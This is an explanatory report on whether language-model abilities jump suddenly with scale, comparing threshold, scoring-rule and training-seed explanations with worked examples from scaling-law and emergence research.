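# Sudden capability jumps with scale: thresholds, measurement effects, or shifting odds across training runs

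## Smooth loss, sudden scores, and how a jump is measured

A sudden capability jump with scale is a sharp rise in a language model's score on some task between one model size and the next. Researchers first reported such jumps in GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2020, and many call the abilities involved "emergent". Scale can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the number or width of its layers, the amount of training text, or the computation used in training. The jumps attract attention because the same models' average error at predicting text falls smoothly, and because someone who had tested only the smaller models would not have expected the larger ones to succeed. Researchers disagree about whether the ability itself appears suddenly, whether the scoring rule makes it look sudden, and how much depends on chance in training.

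### Pretraining loss and its power law

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict each token from the ones before it. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. If the token that actually comes next had probability p, the model's loss at that position is −log p. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for one half, and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Pretraining loss is the average loss over many tokens of ordinary text. Some papers report perplexity instead, the exponential of the loss, which rises and falls with it.

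After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning to teach their models to solve science problems or write code. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage, though researchers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends.

Loss falls with scale in a remarkably regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on as many as 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, in the amount of data and in the amount of computation, so long as a shortage of the other two did not hold the model back. For the number of parameters N, their fit was

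loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The small exponent means that loss falls steadily, but large increases in model size bring only small improvements. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. By this formula, going from 100 million parameters to a billion lowers the loss from about 2.83 to 2.38. The exponents for data and for efficiently allocated computation were about as small, at 0.095 and 0.050.

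A formula of this kind implies that loss would approach zero as models grew without limit, which is impossible because nobody can predict every next word of a text. Later versions therefore add a floor: loss = floor + a × (scale)^−α, where a and α are constants fitted to the data. The part of the loss above the floor falls in a nearly straight line when both axes are logarithmic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the power law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem, because the slope can differ between experimental regimes. This report needs only the local pattern, which is that loss falls smoothly with scale within a family of models trained in the same way.

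In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the losses of the company's models on a fixed sample of its code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for its latest models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The lines show loss by release date, not by scale, so the change in slope need not be a break in the smooth curve that relates loss to scale. Loss can follow a power law in scale and still fall faster from year to year if developers scale up faster or find better methods. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing.

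### Scores that stay flat and then leap

A downstream task is a test given to a trained model, such as a set of addition problems or multiple-choice questions. Each test has a chance level, which is the score that guessing would earn. It is 25 percent for questions with four options and nearly zero for addition problems where the model has to write out the answer.

On some of these tests, small models stay at chance over a wide range of sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects many cases. In one, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication through several tenfold increases in training computation, then scored well above zero at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing,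 while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better.

Accuracy on three-digit addition rises much more abruptly with scale than loss falls. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), cites accuracy of 1 percent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent for one with 13 billion, and 80 percent for one with 175 billion. The largest model has about 13 times as many parameters as the middle one. If the power law of Kaplan and colleagues extends that far, loss would have fallen by less than a fifth between those two models, while accuracy rose tenfold. A sharp rise like this between two neighbouring scales is a breakthrough. Researchers still cannot tell from the loss where a breakthrough will come. OpenAI says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss value.

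The series also has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the addition figures cannot show whether performance jumps suddenly or rises steeply but gradually.

A single model can also improve suddenly during training, staying near chance for thousands of steps and then mastering a task within a few hundred. One well-known form is grokking, in which a model starts to do well on unseen examples long after its loss on the training examples has stopped falling. Jumps during training and jumps with scale need not occur together. Every model in a family might learn a task abruptly, yet if all of them trained for long enough, they would score alike regardless of size. Plots of score against pretraining loss mix the two kinds of jump, because a model can reach a given loss either by being larger or by training for longer. The dispute here is mainly about how finished models of different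 sizes compare.

### Linearity and breakthroughness

Judging by eye whether a curve jumps is unreliable, so the creators of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers, proposed two numbers for it. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) restate both in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Put the models in order of scale and write down their scores. The steps are the differences between neighbouring scores. The signed range, I, is the highest score minus the lowest, with a plus sign if the highest belongs to a larger model than the lowest does and a minus sign if it belongs to a smaller one. Then

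linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

Linearity and breakthroughness differ only in the kind of average they use: linearity uses the mean of the squared steps, and breakthroughness uses the median. One huge step raises the mean a great deal, which lowers linearity, but hardly affects the median. Breakthroughness therefore compares the whole rise with a typical step, and is large when most steps are tiny and one or two account for nearly all of the rise.

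If five models score 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.83 and 0.85, the range is 0.84 and the steps between scores are 0.01, 0.01, 0.80 and 0.02. The squared steps are 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.64 and 0.0004, with a mean of about 0.160 and a median of 0.00025. Dividing the range by the square roots of the mean and median, about 0.400 and 0.0158, gives a linearity of about 2.1 and a breakthroughness of about 53. If the scores were instead spread evenly over the same range, at 0.01, 0.22, 0.43, 0.64 and 0.85, every step would be 0.21, so the mean and median of the squared steps would be the same and both measures would equal 4.

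For a curve that never goes down, linearity ranges from the square root of the number of steps, when the whole rise happens in one step, to the number of steps, when every step rises by the same amount. With four steps the range is 2 to 4, so the jumping curve's 2.1 is close to the minimum. Breakthroughness has no upper limit.

Both formulas use the order of the models by size, but not the sizes themselves, so the result depends on which sizes were trained. Suppose three more models fill the gap in the jumping curve and score 0.23, 0.43 and 0.63. The typical step is now 0.20, and breakthroughness drops from 53 to 4.2. If all three instead scored 0.03, or all three scored 0.83, breakthroughness would rise to 84. A high value from a handful of models is a reason to train more models of intermediate size, but it doesn't establish how they would score.

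Researchers also haven't agreed on the value at which a curve counts as a breakthrough. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used the breakthroughness formula under the name "emergence score" and, according to the survey by Berti and colleagues, counted only scores above 100. Berti and colleagues call this cutoff notably stringent and suggest that anything from 20 to 100 might reasonably qualify. The jumping curve above would meet the looser cutoff but not the stricter one. The survey's own example of a discontinuous jump, in which four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, has a value of only 8.5 and would meet neither.

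### One run per scale

So far each model size has had one score. But training involves chance, and a second run of the same recipe gives a somewhat different model. Before training starts, a program sets the network's weights to random numbers and shuffles the training text. It generates both the weights and the order of the text from a number called the random seed. A run should in principle repeat itself if the seed, code and hardware stay the same, so researchers change the seed to get an independent run of the same recipe.

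Scaling plots usually show one run per scale, or at most the average of a few, because training a large model many times costs too much. Each point is in effect a separate draw, although the line through the points can look like the history of one model as it grows. Researchers often keep the seed fixed across sizes, but Zhao and colleagues point out that the initial weights a seed produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another.

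How much this matters depends on how much the draws differ, and for general language modelling they seem to differ little. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to Pythia, an openly released family of models, to give ten seeds at each of five sizes. It found language modelling largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. But ten runs can easily miss a rare outcome. If one run in twenty went badly wrong, a set of ten would contain no such run about 60 percent of the time.

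Many runs at one scale give a distribution of scores, which can be summarised by its mean (the average) or its mode (the most common score). When the scores form a single group, the mean and mode are close together, and either summarises them well. In a bimodal distribution, the scores form two separate groups, and the mean can be a score that hardly any run obtained.

If 60 of 100 runs at one scale score about 0.05 and the other 40 score about 0.95, the mean is 0.41 and the mode is 0.05. If the proportions reverse at the next scale, the mean rises to 0.59 but the mode jumps to 0.95. Someone who trained one model at each scale would have a 36 percent chance (0.6 × 0.6) of seeing a low score followed by a high one, a 48 percent chance of seeing no change, and a 16 percent chance that the larger model would appear to have lost the ability.

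### Three positions

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, with scores near chance up to some critical scale. On this view, extrapolating from the smaller models will not predict the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that models' error on each token shrinks smoothly with scale, and that the researcher's choice of scoring rule turns this into a jump. Exact match, for example, gives 1 for a completely correct answer and 0 for anything else. They expect the jump to disappear under a continuous metric, which changes only slightly when the model's probabilities change slightly.

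Zhao and colleagues propose that, near a breakthrough, some training runs at each scale fail and others succeed, and that the share of successes changes gradually as models grow. A curve drawn from one run per scale would then jump wherever a failed run happens to be followed by a successful one.

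## The case that abilities appear at a threshold of scale

Wei and colleagues borrowed their idea of emergence from physics. In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large collections of simple parts behave in ways that nobody could predict from the behaviour of a few parts. Water, for example, stays liquid as it cools degree by degree, and then freezes. Wei and colleagues think some abilities of language models appear in a similar way. As a developer steadily adds parameters and computation, the model at some point becomes able to do something that no smaller version could do at all.

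Wei and colleagues accept that better data or a better training method can lower the scale at which an ability appears, so the threshold depends on how a model is trained as well as on the ability.

### Choosing the cases

Most of their cases come from earlier papers by other researchers. Many involve few-shot prompting, in which the researcher puts a few solved examples in the model's input before a new question, without training the model further. Others are techniques that help only large models. For instance, prompting a model to write out its intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only once models reached about 100 billion parameters.

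Wei and colleagues also sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. Their definition leaves room for judgement about what counts as "near chance", so they labelled a task emergent only if two of them agreed. They listed 67 emergent tasks, 58 on which scores rose smoothly, 45 on which no model beat chance, and 40 that fit none of these groups, often because the scores were noisy or unrelated to scale. About a third of the tasks therefore showed jumps, and the type of task was a poor guide to which ones did. Arithmetic had supplied some of the earliest examples, yet a relatively low share of the arithmetic tasks were emergent.

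One striking case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one solved example, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters, and neither did Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design or training objective caused the failure, and they suggested trying a different design. But Google's PaLM, which kept the same basic design, beat chance at 540 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, a test with questions that invite common falsehoods, DeepMind's Gopher models stayed at chance up to 7 billion parameters, but the 280-billion-parameter version scored more than 20 points above chance.

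Harder versions of a task tend to need larger models. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, the 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit addition problems about half the time but rarely solved three-digit ones. The 175-billion-parameter model got every two-digit addition right but scored only 29.2 percent on two-digit multiplication.

Wei and colleagues recognised that exact-match scoring alone could produce jumps like these. In an appendix, they used every metric BIG-Bench provides to rescore three emergent tasks in which the model writes out its answer, and the jump appeared under all of them. The metrics included BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with the correct one, and BLEURT, which uses a trained model to judge how close the two are in meaning.

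So exact-match scoring can't fully explain the results on those three tasks. A scoring effect is still possible, though, because partial-credit metrics are also based only on the text the model writes. Suppose the model's probability for the right word rises from 1 percent to 30 percent while its probability for a wrong word stays at 40 percent. If the model always writes its most likely word, it will still write the wrong one, and its score on any such metric won't change.

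### Why there might be a threshold

Wei and colleagues suggest two reasons why an ability might require a certain scale. The number of layers a model needs may grow at least in proportion to the number of sequential steps in a problem, and a test of factual knowledge may require enough parameters to store the facts. They proved neither, but other researchers have since proved that the number of layers matters a great deal for one simple task.

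In the induction heads task, a model finds the last earlier occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that came after it. After "A 7 B 4 A", the answer is 7. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can do this with two layers. The first layer labels each position with the token before it, and the second finds the position whose label matches the current token. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a single layer can't do this unless it is enormous.

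Sanford and colleagues base their proof on a communication problem. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob has a number that identifies the bit he needs. If Alice doesn't know Bob's number and can send only one message, it must contain at least k bits. The proof puts Alice's bits and Bob's number into a single sequence of 2k + 1 tokens, arranged so that the correct final output is the bit Bob needs. In a one-layer transformer, each attention head (the part that gathers information from earlier tokens) computes a weighted average over the sequence. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her own tokens and send Bob only the totals, and Bob can add his and read off the answer. The size of the totals in bits is proportional to h × m × p, where h is the number of heads, m is the number of values used to represent each token, and p is the number of bits in each value. Since the message must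 contain at least k bits, h × m × p has to grow in proportion to the length of the sequence. With two layers, h and m can stay fixed while p grows only with the logarithm of the length.

For long sequences, adding a second layer makes the task possible at a practical size. This is a true threshold that no choice of metric or random seed can remove, but it is far below the sizes in the dispute, where even small models have a dozen layers. The theorem also concerns only what a network can represent, so it shows that some models must fail but not that training will succeed in the others.

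Showing that a certain size is enough does not establish a threshold, because a smaller model might succeed in another way. For example, in a harder version of the task, the model must match the last k tokens instead of one. Researchers had shown that three layers were enough for any k, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) then proved that two are enough.

Extra heads can also have a more gradual effect than extra layers. In *Selective Induction Heads* (2025), the next token depends on an earlier one at a fixed distance, and the model has to work out that distance from the sequence. Two-layer models failed with every combination of heads the researchers tried. In deeper models, adding heads to the second layer brought performance steadily closer to the best possible, until the number of heads matched the number of possible distances.

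A task may also need several skills at once. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes asking models of the GPT-3 family who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The smallest assigned almost no probability to the right answers. Larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions, apparently without distinguishing "first" from "second", and only the largest got both right. A score on the second question would stay at zero until a model had the last skill it needed.

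The need to combine several skills explains a steep rise in performance better than it explains a threshold. If a task needs five independent skills and a model applies each correctly 60 percent of the time, the model succeeds on about 8 percent of attempts. If it applies each correctly 90 percent of the time, it succeeds on about 59 percent. This is a large increase, but the ability doesn't appear at any particular model size.

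### From model size to pretraining loss

Model size alone is a poor guide to where the jumps occur. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion did not. This PaLM model also used less training computation than either.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proposes that abilities appear at a threshold of pretraining loss. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, using the same text sources, tokenization and basic design for each. They saved a checkpoint, or copy of the model, about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 sets of questions. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, varying the model size and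 the amount of text.

Scores for models of different sizes fell on the same curve when plotted against loss. A small model with long training and a large model with short training scored about the same if their losses matched. On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved from the beginning as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance level until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

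Du and colleagues therefore call an ability emergent if it is absent at higher loss and present at lower loss. Their definition also yields a threshold in size. Suppose the ability appears when loss falls below η, and every model trains on the same number of tokens, so that

loss = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the floor, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. Then the ability appears when

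N > N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Because α is small, the required size is very sensitive to the threshold. With the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found, lowering η − L∞ by 5 percent roughly doubles the size needed. A smaller model can reach the same loss with more or better data, which could explain why the critical size varies so much between families. Families are hard to compare, though, because loss also depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

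### Three metrics that turn together

Accuracy on a multiple-choice question is all or nothing, so Du and colleagues also scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The other was the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth:

Brier score = average over questions of Σ (y − p)²

The sum runs over the options. For each one, p is the probability the model assigns to it, and y is 1 if the option is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better.

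Accuracy and the probability of the correct option both began to rise at the turning point of 2.2, where the Brier score also began to beat guessing. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to argue that jumps disappear under a continuous metric. If all-or-nothing scoring were the only cause, the turning point should have disappeared under the Brier score too.

The Brier score had been falling before that point, but Du and colleagues explain why this need not mean progress. A model that always gives 25 percent to each of four options scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. One that always gives 100 percent to option A scores 0 when A is correct and 2 when it isn't, for an average of 1.5. The first model's score is half the second's, though neither uses the question. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model is doing better than it could by ignoring the questions. The probability given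 to the correct option is a simpler check, because both of these models average exactly 25 percent.

Du and colleagues make the same objection to the four BIG-Bench tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues scored in this way. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options. If so, only the largest model beat guessing on those tasks, and the smaller models' scores improved smoothly without the models getting better at answering the questions.

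This is good evidence against a purely metric-based account, but it supports a bend in the curve rather than a leap, because the scores climb gradually after 2.2. The flat part may not be perfectly flat either. With MMLU's 14,042 questions, sampling error alone is about 0.4 percentage points, so a very slow early rise would be hard to see.

It is also unclear which ability appears at the bend. Zhao and colleagues attribute the jump on MMLU to models learning to answer in the multiple-choice format. If so, the jump is a poor measure of when models acquire the knowledge. But Du and colleagues found that RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start, which counts against format as the full explanation. They suggest that MMLU jumps later because it is harder.

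### One run at each size

The most serious weakness in the case for a fixed threshold is that neither paper repeated its training runs with different seeds. Wei and colleagues had only a handful of sizes per model family, often far apart. Gopher, for example, goes from 7 billion parameters to 280 billion. With one run at each size, a model that fails may be too small, or it may be an unlucky run of a size that often succeeds.

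When only one model is trained at each size, gradually changing odds can look like a sudden jump, and where the jump appears depends partly on luck. Suppose the chance that a run learns some ability is 10, 30, 70 and 90 percent at four successive sizes. Training one model at each size then gives a 74 percent chance of seeing a single clean switch from failure to success. The switch falls between the middle two sizes in just over half of those cases and somewhere else in the rest.

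In the data of Wei and colleagues, GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters and LaMDA with 29 billion used almost the same training computation, about 2.3 × 10²² operations. GPT-3 had begun to do arithmetic at that point, but LaMDA's accuracy stayed near zero until the model had 68 billion parameters and about five times the computation. The training text, the model design or luck might explain the difference, but we can't tell which from one run of each model.

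Du and colleagues have far more data points, roughly 200 checkpoints from the three main runs. But checkpoints from one run share their initial weights and the order of their text, so they are not independent tests. The 28 smaller models don't add evidence for the threshold, because all of them stayed close to chance on the four tests that show it, so the evidence for 2.2 comes from three runs. Their agreement is some evidence, since chance alone would probably have scattered the turning points, but three runs are too few to show how often a fourth would differ. This is worth checking because *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that abilities appeared abruptly and at random in small Pythia models with ten seeds per size.

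Zhao and colleagues accept that a model needs some minimum capacity, but argue that this minimum can be well below the size at which a jump appears in single runs.

### The view since 2024

The models in both papers are now old. Du's models scored near zero on GSM8K for much of their training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.4 percent on the same benchmark, according to the survey by Berti and colleagues. They regard the question of thresholds as open and describe newer evidence on both sides.

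Some evidence favours the emergence view. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large body of web text. Below a certain model size, or a certain share of biographies, models memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. The transition remained when they measured loss. They argue that a small model lowers its overall loss more by using its limited capacity on web text, and learns the biographies only once it has capacity to spare.

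Sun and Wang (2025), by contrast, analysed two sets of publicly ranked models, of 1,186 and 4,569, and found no sharp transition with size on any of 12 benchmarks. This is evidence against a universal threshold, but weaker evidence against the one Wei and colleagues propose. If the critical size varies by training recipe, pooling thousands of recipes would smooth out the separate jumps.

Berti and colleagues consider the evidence for a threshold in loss correlational and suspect that some common cause drives both loss and ability. They also cite two models with nearly equal loss that differed by up to seven points in accuracy.

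Other critics object to defining emergence by the shape of a curve. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, imagines that developers had only ever built large models. No ability would then count as emergent under Wei and colleagues' definition, because there would be no smaller models that lacked it, yet its causes inside the network would be the same. Berti and colleagues similarly want evidence of an internal mechanism that explains the ability, and they note that researchers have yet to look for one for most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued.

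Yang and colleagues (2025) found attention heads that turn tokens into abstract variables in three model families, at sizes from 2 to 72 billion parameters. Four GPT-2 models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, lacked robust versions of these heads and did poorly on the corresponding reasoning task. This suggests that the heads emerge with scale, but GPT-2 is also older and was trained on different data, so the comparison can't show that size made the difference.

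## The case that the scoring rule makes the jump

Schaeffer and colleagues agree that scores on many tasks jump with scale, but they doubt that the models themselves change suddenly. They think models get steadily better at predicting each token of an answer, and that the researcher's scoring rule turns this steady progress into a jump. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the effect to hurdling. An athlete in training may jump slightly higher each week, but a coach who notes only whether the athlete clears a one-metre hurdle will record a long run of failures and then, suddenly, successes.

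Schaeffer and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award for this work at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference, but they had softened their claim by then. In their May 2023 preprint, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the final version, they call it possibly responsible for some of them and add that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was bolder in an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming".

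### From loss per token to exact match

Suppose that a model's average loss per token on the answers to some task falls smoothly as its number of parameters N grows. Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law as their example:

loss = (c / N)^α

where c and α are positive constants. The argument needs only a smooth decline, not this exact formula. Since the loss on a token is −log p, the probability p of the correct token is

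p = exp(−loss)

Now suppose that the correct answer has L tokens and the researcher scores by exact match. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

exact match = p^L = exp(−L × loss)

The researcher could instead use token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's output into the correct answer. Leaving aside additions and deletions, its expected value is the length of the answer times the error rate:

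edit distance = L × (1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, the two rules give these results:

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

The expected number of wrong tokens falls by one when p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and by one again when p rises from 0.7 to 0.9, but exact match rises by 14 percentage points in the first step and 42 in the second. Longer answers make the contrast greater. With 20 tokens, exact match is below 0.1 percent at p = 0.7, about 12 percent at 0.9 and 54 percent at 0.97.

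Multiple-choice questions need a different argument, because the model only has to pick one option. BIG-Bench's multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, a rise in the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the grade from 0 to 1. But a benchmark score averages over many questions. If the correct option becomes the most probable at different model sizes on different questions, the average rises gradually. It jumps only if this happens on many questions at about the same size, which the all-or-nothing grade doesn't explain.

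### A rough check on three-digit addition

GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition, 1, 8 and 80 percent, allow a simple test of the exact-match formula. Taking logarithms gives

−log(exact match) = L × (c / N)^α

The left-hand side is 4.61 for the smallest model, 2.53 for the middle one and 0.22 for the largest. L is the same for all three, so it cancels when we compare them, and only α determines how fast the values should fall with size.

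The scores of the two smaller models, which have 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, imply an α of about 0.9. If the same power law holds up to 175 billion parameters, the largest model should score about 79 percent, close to its actual 80 percent. So the jump from 8 to 80 percent could be part of the earlier trend. But this is only one task with three models, and the scores are rounded. If the smallest model's true score were 0.5 percent, the prediction would be 87 percent, and if it were 1.5 percent, the prediction would be 71 percent.

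The scoring rule can explain how a smooth decline in loss produces a jump in accuracy, but not why models improve so much faster at addition than at predicting text. The α of 0.9 in this calculation is about 12 times the exponent Kaplan and colleagues found for general text. At that rate, the loss on addition would have to fall about elevenfold between the two larger models, while the loss on general text falls by less than a fifth.

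### When errors are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not independent and that the error rate varies, but they consider the approximation good enough to reproduce the shape of the published curves.

If a model samples each token from its own probabilities, its chance of writing the whole answer to a problem is exactly the product of the probabilities it gives each correct token, given the correct tokens before it. The formula is approximate because it uses one average p for every token and every problem. Suppose half the problems are easy, with p = 0.99 per token, and half are hard, with p = 0.5. The average p is 0.745, so the formula gives an exact-match score of 23 percent for five-token answers. The true score is 49 percent, because the model gets nearly all the easy problems right.

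Researchers now apply the same formula to AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time. Its chance of an error-free run drops below one half at 69 steps. The paper treats this calculation as only a baseline, because an agent may recover from a mistake, and one mistake may make others more likely.

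*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) compares the formula with real results on chains of up to 20 subtasks, in which an agent sends requests to software services. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 percent of the subtasks when it did them separately, which predicts a pass rate of about 35 percent for a chain of 20, but its actual rate was 72.7 percent. Lenient grading probably accounts for part of the difference, since an agent working through a chain doesn't have to pass every intermediate check again. Still, the independence formula predicts the general shape of a curve better than it predicts a particular model's score.

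### Too few test problems

Small test sets can make a jump look sharper. With 100 problems, the lowest score above zero is 1 percent. If a small model gets each token right with probability 0.3, its true exact-match score on five-token answers is about 0.24 percent. It would have a 78 percent chance of getting all 100 problems wrong, in which case a researcher might conclude that it can't do the task at all. On 10,000 problems, it would get about 24 right.

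Schaeffer and colleagues add that most model families have few large models. If accuracy climbs steeply between two sizes and nobody has trained a model in between, the plot shows a jump.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested these ideas on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to the public in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked each model to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Then they scored the same outputs by exact match and edit distance.

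Exact match produced the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits, while edit distance improved gradually with model size. Roughly as the formulas imply, each extra digit multiplied accuracy by a similar factor, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length. When the researchers generated more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance by exact match.

Berti and colleagues think this evidence is weaker than it looks. To show that the small models' accuracy was above zero, Schaeffer and colleagues plotted it on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 0.1 to 1 percent takes up as much space as a rise from 10 to 100 percent. On an ordinary axis, most of the rise still comes at the largest size. Berti and colleagues also point out that the claimed match between the formula and the data rests on visual comparison, with no statistical test.

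The logarithmic axis is reasonable for checking whether small models have any ability, and the formula implies a steep rise on an ordinary axis. The new test data are therefore evidence against the claim that small models lack the ability. But they can't show that accuracy rises smoothly between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, because they include no model in that 26-fold range.

Edit distance is also a poor measure of arithmetic. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one wrong digit, but its answer is off by 7,000. A model's edit distance can also improve without the model getting better at addition. If it merely learns to write the right number of digits, its answers will need fewer insertions and deletions.

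### A survey of BIG-Bench metrics

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that if an ability really appears suddenly, the jump should appear under every reasonable metric. They computed the emergence score (breakthroughness) for combinations of task, metric and model family in BIG-Bench. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps, and several of those five are nonlinear or discontinuous.

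They also worry that, with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some combinations might jump through noise alone. They put the total at about a million combinations, but their own figures multiply to only 88,000, even if every task uses every metric. The concern is still reasonable at the smaller number.

A high emergence score doesn't prove there is a jump, so "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" uses a list of tasks that people had judged by eye. Only four metrics showed jumps on that list, and two of them, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for over 92 percent of the cases.

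### What the 92 percent counts

The list comes from *137 emergent abilities of large language models* by Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 paper on emergence. It gives 67 BIG-Bench tasks and the model with which each ability appeared, but not the metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues got the 92 percent by counting the metrics under which the listed jumps appear. If each task counts once, the other two metrics account for at most five tasks.

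In this result, the remaining 8 percent is the share of hand-labelled cases that used a metric other than the two most common ones. That metric may be just as sharp, and no one showed that these cases keep their jumps when it changes, so the 8 percent is not an estimate of how many jumps are real. Zhao and colleagues misread the result when they cite it as showing that 8 percent of the BIG-Bench datasets with high breakthroughness remain emergent.

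For the same reason, the 92 percent is not the share of jumps that disappear under a continuous metric. Measuring that share would require rescoring each case, which Schaeffer and colleagues did for only a few. They also don't compare the 92 percent with the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that used multiple-choice grade or exact match. If that share were 90 percent, about 90 percent of the jumps would fall under those two metrics even if the choice of metric had no effect.

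### Changing the metric for LaMDA

Direct evidence on BIG-Bench comes from Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were publicly available. When Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's performance seemed to jump under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

They did this for four tasks, but Berti and colleagues note that one of them, matching Swahili and English proverbs, had shown no jump under the original metric either. By contrast, Du and colleagues found that the turning point on MMLU and C-Eval remained under the Brier score.

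Wei and colleagues had already examined LaMDA's loss on six tasks with jumps in accuracy or similar scores. On all six, loss improved among the smaller models while their scores stayed near chance. This supports the view that all-or-nothing scoring hides some progress. But on the three tasks where the model writes out its answer, the loss curve also bent at about the size where the score jumped.

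On the three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options rose together at first as models grew. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models produce fewer extreme probabilities, which lowers the average loss and the Brier score even if the models are no better at telling correct options from incorrect ones. In LaMDA, the two log-probabilities diverged only at a certain size, where accuracy also rose substantially. A smooth fall in loss can therefore include a long stretch in which models become less overconfident but no more accurate.

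### Partial credit can be sharp too

Wei and colleagues found that jumps on three written-answer tasks remained under BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that these metrics can also change sharply. BLEU multiplies the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words, and then takes a root. If no run of four words matches, the score is zero. A model that gets each word right half the time gets four in a row right about 6 percent of the time, while one that is right 90 percent of the time does so about 66 percent of the time. In simulations, Schaeffer and colleagues found that a version of ROUGE also falls sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly, for instance from 5 to 10 percent.

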